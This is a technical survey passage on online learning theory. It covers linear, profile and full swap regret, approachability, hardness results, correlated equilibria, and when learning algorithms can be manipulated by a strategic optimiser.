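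If the features are continuous, playing single points is enough in principle. Brouwer's theorem gives every map in Φᵐ a fixed point, so the reduction of Gordon and colleagues works. But computing these fixed points can be intractable, and a reduction by Hazan and Kale shows that a learner who plays single points cannot avoid computing them.

An efficient learner on the cube [0, 1]^d would give an efficient way to find approximate fixed points of any self-map φ in the class. Whenever the learner plays p, the adversary answers with a loss vector of length 1/√d that points from φ(p) towards p. Playing φ(p) instead would have reduced the loss in that round by ‖p − φ(p)‖/√d. If the average regret is at most ε, then in some round p was within ε√d of φ(p).

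*Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is PPAD-hard even for swaps of degree 2. PPAD-hard problems are at least as hard as finding approximate Brouwer fixed points in general, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The proof uses products of pairs of coordinates to simulate the gates of circuits whose consistent states are hard to find. The hardness applies when the learner must keep its average regret below a small constant divided by √d.

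Against a learner who plays distributions, the same adversary can only force the *average* of φ(p) − p to be small. A distribution for which this average is small is called an expected fixed point, and it is easy to find. The learner can take the points p, φ(p), φ(φ(p)) and so on, as in the earlier proof for affine maps, but play the uniform distribution over them instead of their average. This works even if φ has no fixed point. For example, the map of [−1, 1] that sends every p ≥ 0 to −1 and every p < 0 to 1 has no fixed point, but the uniform distribution over −1 and 1 has an average displacement of 0.

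In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used expected fixed points to extend the semi-separation method to Φᵐ. Given a map φ that may send points outside P, their oracle returns either an expected fixed point or a point of P that φ sends outside P. The resulting learner needs poly(k)/ε² rounds to reduce its average regret to ε. They did not try to optimise the power of k.

### How large are the norms?

The bound for the response-based algorithm is more explicit, but Anagnostides and colleagues do not bound its norms for general features, as they did for affine maps with John's theorem. A poor choice of features can make the coefficients enormous. On [−1, 1], the polynomial

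512p¹⁰ − 1280p⁸ + 1120p⁶ − 400p⁴ + 50p² − 1

never leaves the interval, but its coefficient vector has length about 1,800. With the powers 1, p, …, p¹⁰ as features and losses in [−1, 1], the regret bound is therefore at least 24,000√T.

A change of coordinates helps here too, applied this time to the features. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved a theorem on the design of experiments in 1960 that plays the part of John's theorem. If the features are continuous and none is a linear combination of the others, there are a probability distribution ν on P and a linear change of features with two properties:

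- The average of m(p)⊗m(p) under ν is the identity matrix.
- No feature vector is longer than √D.

By the first property, ‖M‖² is the average of ‖φ(p)‖² under ν. Since φ(p) lies in P, ‖M‖ is at most the length of the longest action. In the action coordinates that gave the d√T bound, actions have length at most √d and losses at most 1. Hence

regret ≤ 4√T · √D · √d = 4√(kT).

The regret bound is about 13√T for polynomials of degree 10 on the interval. For affine maps, it is 4√(d(d+1))·√T on every convex set, whereas earlier bounds had extra factors for sets without symmetry.

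This settles how small the norms can be made, but not how to compute the right features. For polynomials on a general convex set, even checking the length of the longest feature vector requires maximising a polynomial over P, which is intractable in general. Zhang and colleagues use Legendre polynomials, which have the first property for the uniform distribution on a cube after rescaling. Their norm bounds are polynomial in k for a fixed degree, but much looser.

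### What is missing

No lower bound of order √(kT) is known beyond the affine case. Since Φᵐ contains the affine self-maps when the features include p and 1, some sets still force regret of order d√T for large T. For degree 2, k is about d³/2, so the upper bound is larger than this by a factor of order √d. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, on some sets whose dimension is only a power of log k, a learner can need at least √k/4 rounds to reach a small average regret ε. The number of rounds must therefore grow with a power of k, but this result does not determine which power.

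The other gap concerns the inner game. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open when an oracle for P is enough to solve it efficiently. For an arbitrary U it can be NP-hard even on the cube [−1, 1]^d with its polar as the loss set. Suppose only the first row of U is nonzero, so that the payoff is ℓ₁f(p) with

f(p) = c + (sum of pᵢpⱼ over the edges of a graph).

If f is positive somewhere, the value of the game is positive exactly when f is positive on the whole cube. The minimum of f is at a corner, and each corner splits the graph's vertices into two groups. At a corner, f equals c + E minus twice the number of edges between the groups, where E is the number of edges in the graph. Solving the game therefore tells us whether some split cuts at least (c + E)/2 edges, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

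Any μ and any s in the target with ⟨U, κ − s⟩ ≤ 0 will do, so the learner does not need to solve this game. The forecasting method of Farina and Perdomo finds such a pair efficiently, up to a small error, by playing best responses to random forecasts. It also covers some classes with infinitely many features, as long as a kernel gives the inner products between feature vectors.

### All functions at once

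A learner who plays single points cannot keep full swap regret low even on the interval [−1, 1], because the swaps may be discontinuous. An adversary can choose ℓ = 1 whenever p ≥ 0 and ℓ = −1 whenever p < 0. The swap that sends every p ≥ 0 to −1 and every p < 0 to 1 then lowers the loss by at least 1 in every round, so the full swap regret is at least T.

Randomising between −1 and 1 solves the problem on the interval, because the learner then has only two actions to swap. The same idea works on any polytope with few corners. The strategy sets of sequential games can have exponentially many corners. On these sets, TreeSwap and the algorithm of Peng and Rubinstein reach average full swap regret ε in n^(Õ(1/ε)) rounds, where n is the number of final nodes in the game tree. This bound is polynomial in n for fixed ε, but exponential in 1/ε.

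Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that some such growth is unavoidable. For some trees, every learner needs at least

exp(C · min{n^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)})

rounds, where C is a positive constant. No algorithm can therefore manage with a number of rounds polynomial in both n and 1/ε, however much it computes in each round.

The proof starts from a lower bound for the simplex and does not use approachability. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* proves this bound, showing that when there are more than 4T actions, an adversary can keep the average swap regret above a constant divided by a power of log T. A sequential game has enough pure strategies to represent all these actions, but its losses must be linear in the strategy vector, so the adversary cannot set each strategy's loss separately.

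Daskalakis and colleagues get around this by representing each action as a random vector whose q entries are all ±1/√q. Two such vectors are almost perpendicular when q is large, so a linear loss aimed at one hardly affects the others. With q = 10,000, for example, there is a more than 99.9% chance that every pair among ten billion random vectors has an inner product below 0.1. The learner cannot guess vectors that the adversary has not yet used, so it does little better in the game than on the huge simplex.

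### Curved losses

In low dimension, full swap regret is manageable even for nonlinear convex losses. According to *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (Hu, Schneider and Wu, 2026), Fishelson and co-authors began the study of this problem in 2025. The learner announces a distribution over actions, the adversary reveals a convex loss function, and the learner then draws its action.

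A simple approach is to play only points on a grid. In d dimensions, a grid with spacing δ has about δ^(−d) points. A standard algorithm has swap regret of order √(δ^(−d)T) on the grid, up to logarithmic factors. If the losses are Lipschitz, meaning that their slopes are bounded, rounding to the grid adds regret of order δT. The best spacing gives total swap regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)), or T^(2/3) on an interval.

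A better rate is possible when the losses are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at least as much as some fixed parabola. Fishelson and co-authors obtained Õ(T^(1/3)) on the interval, using the fact that external regret against such losses is only of order log T. One can run a separate external-regret algorithm for each grid point and round each recommendation at random to neighbouring grid points, keeping its mean unchanged. With grid spacing δ, smoothness limits the expected extra loss from rounding to order δ² per round. In d dimensions, the total regret is then of order δ^(−d) log T + δ²T, and choosing δ to balance the two terms gives T^(d/(d+2)) up to logarithmic factors. This method does not need approachability, but its rate worsens quickly with dimension. For d = 100, an average regret of 0.1 takes on the order of 10⁵¹ rounds.

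That left a puzzle on the interval [0, 1], where general convex losses seemed harder than both linear and strongly convex ones. For external regret, one can replace each convex loss by its tangent at the point played. This fails for swap regret because the tangent depends on which point the learner draws.

Hu and colleagues closed the gap with an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in T and has expected full swap regret of order √T log T.

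| Losses on the interval | Full swap regret | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Õ(√T) | Randomising between the endpoints |
| Smooth and strongly convex | Õ(T^(1/3)) | External-regret algorithms with logarithmic regret |
| Lipschitz and convex | Õ(T^(2/3)) | One fixed grid |
| Lipschitz and convex | O(√T log T) | Grids at several scales |

The proof first reverses the order of play. The adversary announces a distribution over losses, and the learner picks the grid point with the smallest expected loss. No single grid is good enough for this strategy. If the loss is always |p − v| for some fixed v, rounding to the grid adds too much regret unless the grid has about √T points. But if the losses are random and widely spread, then at each grid point some other action looks better in hindsight by chance. With N points this adds regret of order √(NT), which is T^(3/4) for N = √T. The learner therefore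 uses a fine grid when the minima of the announced losses are close together and a coarse one when they are spread out.

The minimax theorem then implies that a learner who moves first can do equally well. Like Blackwell's response condition, the argument starts with a good reply to a known opponent, but it applies the minimax theorem to the whole T-round game instead of one round at a time. To get an efficient algorithm, Hu and colleagues use multi-objective learning, which keeps many running totals small at once and is closely related to approachability.

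The rate is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Suppose a fair coin sets the loss of action p ∈ [0, 1] to either |p| or |p − 1| in each round. Every action has an expected loss of ½ per round, but the better endpoint in hindsight has a total loss lower by order √T. These losses arise in median forecasting, for which the algorithm of Hu and colleagues gives the first calibration guarantee of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

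## What does the guarantee give a player in a game?

In a game, a player's losses depend on what the other players do. The others may also be learning, or one of them may know the player's algorithm and plan ahead to exploit it. If all players keep linear swap regret low, their joint play approaches a form of correlated equilibrium. Low linear swap regret does not always protect a player against an opponent who plans ahead, but keeping κ̄ close to the target set S does.

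### Linear correlated equilibrium

Suppose each player i has a convex action set Pᵢ and a loss that is affine in each player's action separately. Once the others have chosen, player i faces a loss vector, so each player can run the algorithms for linear swap regret.

A probability distribution over joint actions is an ε-linear correlated equilibrium if no player can lower its expected loss by more than ε by applying an affine self-map to its own action while the others keep theirs. Picking one of the T rounds played so far uniformly at random gives a distribution over joint actions. As Pollatos and Marchesi note, the most player i can gain under this distribution equals its linear swap regret divided by T. So if every player's linear swap regret is at most εT, the distribution is an ε-linear correlated equilibrium.

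This equilibrium describes the joint play, including any correlation between the players. Each player's average action need not be a good reply to the others' average actions. That would be closer to a Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently and none gains by deviating. Hartline (2026) explains in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that, for two-player games given by payoff tables, computing a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, whereas a linear program finds a correlated equilibrium.

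On symmetric action sets, the bound 4√(d(d+1))·√T gives an ε-linear correlated equilibrium after 16d(d+1)/ε² rounds, where d is the largest dimension of any player's set. For 10-dimensional cubes and ε = 0.1, that is 176,000 rounds. For general convex sets with the same d and ε, the bound 16√(d(d+1))·√T gives about 2.8 million rounds.

An example that Pollatos and Marchesi take from Farina and Pipis shows what affine swaps can detect. A student is either a good or a bad candidate and sends signal X or Y to a professor. A joint plan fixes one signal for each type, and the professor accepts only the good type's signal. The players cycle through the four possible plans. A bad candidate who looks only at their own planned signal cannot tell which signal the professor will accept, because both are equally likely. The play is therefore an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which allows a player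 to react only to the recommendation for their actual situation.

Let x and y be the probabilities that the good type and the bad type, respectively, send X. The affine swap (x, y) → (x, x) makes the bad type send whatever the good type would have sent, and the professor then always accepts. This raises the student's average payoff from 3.5 to 5, so the play is not a linear correlated equilibrium.

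### Faster rates when all players learn

The d√T lower bound does not apply when all players are learning. In November 2026, Pollatos and Marchesi proved a faster rate for this case, assuming that:

- each action set is a polytope described by a list of inequalities with rational coefficients,
- losses lie between −1 and 1 and are affine in each player's action,
- each player observes its whole loss vector after every round, and
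- all players follow the prescribed rule.

Each player's linear swap regret is then of order T^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors and a polynomial in the length of the game's description. The number of rounds needed to reach an ε-linear correlated equilibrium grows like ε^(−3/2), up to similar factors, instead of ε^(−2). In sequential games where players never forget what they knew or did, the regret is of order n²M⁴ log T, where n is the number of players and M is the largest number of final action sequences any player has.

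The players do not need to know each other's losses. Each uses only its own action set, its own feedback and a few shared parameters such as the number of players and rounds. The computation per round is polynomial in the length of the game's description and in log T.

The rule is a version of the fixed-point reduction in which the learner predicts that the next loss will resemble the last one. If all players change their actions slowly, their losses also change slowly and the predictions are accurate. However, a small change in a self-map can move its fixed point a long way. On [−1, 1], the maps (1 − δ)p + δ and (1 − δ)p − δ differ by only 2δ, but their fixed points are 1 and −1.

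To limit such jumps, the algorithm adds a penalty that keeps the chosen maps away from the boundary of the set of self-maps. On general polytopes it also pulls every map slightly towards a fixed point q of the action set, by playing the solution of

p = (1 − λ)φ(p) + λq.

With q = 0 and λ much larger than δ, the two actions in the example move from 1 and −1 to about δ/λ and −δ/λ. The pull adds regret of order λT, and the remaining instability adds regret of order λ^(−1/2). Setting λ = T^(−2/3) makes both of order T^(1/3). In sequential games, Pollatos and Marchesi prove that the penalty is enough without the pull.

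The constants are very large. For two players on 10-dimensional cubes, the bound is about 5.7 million · T^(1/3) log T, which falls below the adversarial bound of 42√T only after about 5 × 10⁴² rounds. For two players who each have the small decision tree of Farina and Pipis, where M = 7, the bound is about 1.5 million · log T, which falls below the corresponding adversarial bound after about 200 billion rounds. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual play may converge much sooner.

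For games with few pure strategies, Pollatos and Marchesi cite an even stronger result from 2026, which bounds full swap regret in self-play by a quantity that does not grow with T. The bound is polynomial in the number of pure strategies, which can be exponential in the dimension of a polytope.

### How an opponent can exploit a learner

Suppose only one player runs a learning algorithm. The opponent, called the optimiser, knows the algorithm and plans its whole sequence of actions. Assume for now that each of the optimiser's actions determines a different loss vector ℓ for the learner, so we can treat ℓ as the action.

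The optimiser's payoff is a linear function F of κ = (ℓ⊗p, ℓ). To include payoff terms that depend only on p, we can append a 1 to every loss vector and a 0 to every action. This leaves the losses unchanged and makes p a row of ℓ⊗p.

The Stackelberg value is the most the optimiser can get by committing to one action when the learner replies with a best response, with ties broken in the optimiser's favour:

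Stack(F) = max over ℓ in L and best responses p to ℓ of F(ℓ⊗p, ℓ).

Against a learner with low external regret, the optimiser can essentially get this value by repeating one action. A learning algorithm is manipulable if, for some F, the optimiser can do better on average in the long run by varying its actions. The learner usually does not know F, so a non-manipulable algorithm has to prevent this for every F.

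Low external regret does not give this protection. According to Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, 2018 work on auctions showed that a seller can take the entire surplus of a bidder who uses a standard learning algorithm.

The earlier three-action example, with zero external regret and positive linear swap regret, shows how an optimiser can get more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with low external regret. Suppose the learner repeats its three actions from that example as long as the optimiser repeats the three losses, and otherwise switches to regret matching. The learner's external regret is then always low. Let the optimiser's payoff in each round be the amount by which exchanging actions 1 and 2 would have reduced the learner's loss. No exchange improves on a best response, so the Stackelberg value is 0, but the optimiser gets ⅔ per round by repeating the three losses.

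The same construction works for any affine swap, so an algorithm whose linear swap regret grows in proportion to T is always manipulable. The converse is false, as the earlier example on the unit disc shows. The learner there had zero linear swap regret, but κ̄ was outside S. If the optimiser's payoff is the function F that separated κ̄ from S, the Stackelberg value is 1, which the optimiser gets by committing to ℓ = (1, 0). By repeating the example's four rounds, the optimiser gets 1.04 per round instead.

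### Profile swap regret

To measure what the optimiser can exploit, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues ask whether κ̄ could have come from a learner who always gave best responses. One writes κ̄ as a weighted average of possible payoffs,

κ̄ = Σₖ wₖ (ℓₖ⊗pₖ, ℓₖ),

with each pₖ in P and each ℓₖ in L. The pairs (pₖ, ℓₖ) need not have occurred in the game. The average profile swap regret is the smallest average regret over all such decompositions:

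min over decompositions of Σₖ wₖ (⟨ℓₖ, pₖ⟩ − ⟨ℓₖ, b(ℓₖ)⟩).

In an example adapted from one of theirs, the learner makes two yes-or-no choices, each written as 1 or −1, and tries to match a target pair y that the optimiser chooses. The action set is the square [−1, 1]² and the loss vector is ℓ = −y/2, so the learner's loss is −1 if both choices match and 1 if neither does.

| Round | Target y | Learner's action | Loss |
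|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | −1 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | −1 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |

Replacing (−1, −1) by (1, 1) would have saved 2 in the last round, so the average full swap regret is ½. But the target is the same in rounds 1 and 4, and κ̄ depends only on the sum of the two actions played against it. That sum is (0, 0), so we can replace the two actions by (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have the same sum, without changing κ̄.

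After this replacement, the learner plays (1, −1) in two rounds, against the targets (1, 1) and (1, −1), which average to (1, 0). Against that average, the second choice does not affect the loss, so (1, −1) is a best response, with a loss of −½. Similarly, (−1, 1) is a best response to the average of its two targets, which is (0, 1). So κ̄ is an even mixture of two best-response payoffs, and the profile swap regret is zero.

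Profile swap regret always lies between linear and full swap regret:

- **At least linear swap regret.** An affine self-map φ saves the same amount on average whichever decomposition we use, because the saving depends only on κ̄. In each pair of a decomposition, φ saves no more than switching to a best response.
- **At most full swap regret.** Group the rounds by the action played, and pair each action with the average loss vector in its rounds. This is a valid decomposition, and its average regret is exactly the average full swap regret.

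Profile swap regret is zero exactly when some decomposition contains only best responses. If S includes all best responses, this means that κ̄ lies in S.

### Why it decides manipulability

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that, in games where both action sets are polytopes, a learning algorithm is non-manipulable if and only if its total profile swap regret grows more slowly than T. This answers a version of a question that Mansour, Mohri and colleagues raised in 2022.

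Low profile swap regret is sufficient because an optimiser that can only bring κ̄ to points of S gets at most Stack(F). The optimiser's average payoff is F(κ̄), and F is linear, so its maximum over S occurs at one of the best-response payoffs that generate S. That maximum is therefore Stack(F).

For the other direction, suppose the optimiser can keep κ̄ at a point outside S in the long run. A hyperplane separates that point from S, so some linear function is larger at the point than anywhere on S. An optimiser with this payoff function gets more than its Stackelberg value, as in the example on the disc.

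Low profile swap regret can also benefit the learner directly. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that if an algorithm's profile swap regret can grow in proportion to T, there is some optimiser against whom the learner would do strictly better with a no-profile-swap-regret algorithm. They also prove that, except in games with certain ties, a no-profile-swap-regret algorithm gives the optimiser as few options as possible: any κ̄ that the optimiser can bring about against it in the long run is also achievable against every other learner with low external regret.

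If both players keep profile swap regret low, their play approaches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues call a profile correlated equilibrium. In games with finitely many actions, every correlated equilibrium can arise from a mediator who privately recommends an action to each player, with neither gaining by disobeying. On general polytopes, some profile correlated equilibria give the players a pair of payoffs that no such mediator can produce. This cannot happen if either player's action set is a simplex.

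### From distance to the optimiser's gain

Both Blackwell's algorithm and response-based approachability bring κ̄ within 2G/√T of S. Let ‖F‖ be the Euclidean length of F's coefficient vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from κ̄ to the closest point of S changes the optimiser's payoff by at most ‖F‖ times the distance between them. This distance therefore bounds both the learner's linear swap regret and the optimiser's gain from manipulation.

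| Quantity | Average per round | Total over T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from κ̄ to S | 2G/√T | 2G√T |
| Linear swap regret | 4GR/√T | 4GR√T |
| Optimiser's gain above Stack(F) | 2G‖F‖/√T | 2G‖F‖√T |

Published bounds are stated on both the average and the cumulative scale. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues define profile swap distance as the distance from the average payoff to the set with no profile swap regret, but their bound of 2√T, for sets in unit balls, applies to T times that distance. The tutorial chapter *Profile Swap Regret, Manipulability, and Response-Based Approachability* gives 2G/√T on the average scale. It also equates profile swap distance with the distance to S, although a fixed tie-breaking rule can make the distance to S larger. The upper bounds still hold in that case.

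Distance to S and profile swap regret are also different quantities, but on polytopes they shrink at the same rate, up to constants that depend on the game, because profile swap regret is a piecewise linear function of κ̄. The optimiser's largest possible gain at a given κ̄, over all payoff functions with ‖F‖ ≤ 1, is exactly the distance to S.

John's theorem also bounds the optimiser's gain in terms of the dimension. Let P be symmetric, let L be its polar set, and suppose the optimiser's payoffs lie between −1 and 1. Any payoff function has the form F(κ) = ⟨ℓ, Ap + c⟩ for some matrix A and vector c. Since this number is between −1 and 1 for every ℓ in the polar set, Ap + c lies in P for every p in P. The coefficients (A, c) therefore form an affine self-map, and in John's position ‖F‖ is at most √d. Hence

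total gain above the Stackelberg value ≤ 2√(d(d+1))·√T.

For d = 10 and a million rounds, the optimiser gains at most about 0.02 per round by manipulating the learner.

### When the losses do not reveal the opponent's action

A learner who sees only its losses may be less well protected if different actions of the optimiser can produce the same loss vector. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an example in which the optimiser's action has an extra part that never affects the learner's loss. In the matching game, suppose the optimiser also announces a label from 1 to 4, a different one in each round.

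The losses are the same as before, so the profile swap regret calculated from them alone is still zero. But the optimiser's payoff can now depend on which action the learner played with which label. A decomposition that preserves this information must keep rounds 1 and 4 separate, so it can no longer replace (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Under such a decomposition, the profile swap regret is positive, and by the separation argument some optimiser can exploit this play.

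The guarantee from S therefore carries over if the loss vector identifies the optimiser's action. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that a learner who sees only losses needs a stronger guarantee, low polytope swap regret, to be safe in every possible game. Polytope swap regret is calculated by splitting each round's action into corners separately, and it lies between profile and full swap regret.

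### Several learners and one optimiser

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, November 2026) extends these ideas to several learners facing one optimiser. Its example is an online marketplace in which sellers use pricing algorithms and the platform's owner tries to exploit them. All players have finitely many actions. The learners randomise independently, and the optimiser sees their current probabilities before it acts. The learners are jointly non-manipulable if the optimiser can do no better in the long run than its best static strategy, which uses the same probabilities in every round.

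With two learners, low swap regret for each is no longer enough. Suppose both learners use Blum and Mansour's algorithm and each tries to match a bit, 0 or 1, that the optimiser chooses, while the optimiser wants the learners to disagree with each other. If the optimiser alternates between 0 and 1, both learners keep choosing each bit with probability close to ½, so they disagree in about half the rounds. If the optimiser tosses a coin in every round, one bit comes up more often by chance. The learners see the same history and both favour that bit, so they disagree less often. The proven advantage of alternating is about 0.00001 per round, but it does not vanish as T grows.

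To prevent such manipulation, Collina and colleagues replace best responses with Nash equilibria. Each mixed strategy y of the optimiser defines a game among the learners. The target is the convex hull of all joint distributions in which the optimiser plays some y and the learners play a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by y. At every point in this target, each learner has zero swap regret.

The algorithm closely resembles response-based approachability:

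1. Keep the running sum U of the differences between actual payoffs κ and constructed target points s. Here κ records the joint distribution of all players' actions.
2. Form an auxiliary game in which the learners keep their own payoffs and the optimiser's payoff is ⟨U, κ⟩.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of this game. The learners play their part of it, and the whole equilibrium is s.

The learners' strategies are best responses to each other and to the optimiser's fictitious strategy, so s is in the target. The optimiser's fictitious strategy is also a best response in the auxiliary game, so no actual choice gives a larger value of ⟨U, κ⟩. Therefore ⟨U, κ − s⟩ ≤ 0, as in the case of a single learner. Two probability distributions are never more than √2 apart in Euclidean distance, and the Pythagorean lemma gives

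distance from the average payoff to the target ≤ √(2/T).

Reaching the target limits what the optimiser can gain by varying its play, but a static optimiser must also be able to do equally well. The learners' game may have several Nash equilibria, and the algorithm might not settle on the one the optimiser prefers. Collina and colleagues therefore add an opening phase of about T^(2/3) rounds in which the optimiser can signal an equilibrium by how often it plays one of its actions. The learners play that equilibrium as long as the optimiser's later choices fit the signal.

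With several learners, each round requires finding a Nash equilibrium instead of solving a minimax problem, and Collina and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. In their proof, two learners play an arbitrary game that the optimiser cannot affect. The optimiser's payoff is the most that either learner could gain by deviating from its current strategy. No static strategy can earn a positive payoff in the long run against learners with low external regret, so if the learners are also jointly non-manipulable, their strategies must be close to a Nash equilibrium in most rounds. An efficient algorithm for such learners would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem.

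Blackwell's two conditions are also no longer equivalent when learners act independently. Collina and colleagues prove that the half-space condition still characterises the convex, compact targets that independent learners can approach, with a rate still of order 1/√T. The response condition is neither necessary nor sufficient, because the independent joint strategies do not form a convex set and the minimax theorem does not apply to them.

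- **Approachable without a single reply.** Two learners want to play (0, 0) half the time and (1, 1) the other half. They can alternate, but no pair of independent mixed strategies produces this distribution in a single round.
- **A reply to every strategy, but not approachable.** Two learners want all three players to choose the same bit at least half the time. If they know the optimiser's probabilities, both can choose its more likely bit. If they have to move first, and choose 0 with probabilities p and r, the optimiser can reduce the chance of agreement to the smaller of pr and (1 − p)(1 − r), which is never more than ¼.

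Joint non-manipulability requires all learners to follow the protocol. If one stops cooperating, each of the others can still keep its own swap regret low. In the modified algorithm, each learner occasionally tries random actions and compares its payoffs with what the protocol predicts. If they differ too much, the learner switches permanently to a version of Blum and Mansour's algorithm that only requires observing the learner's own payoffs.
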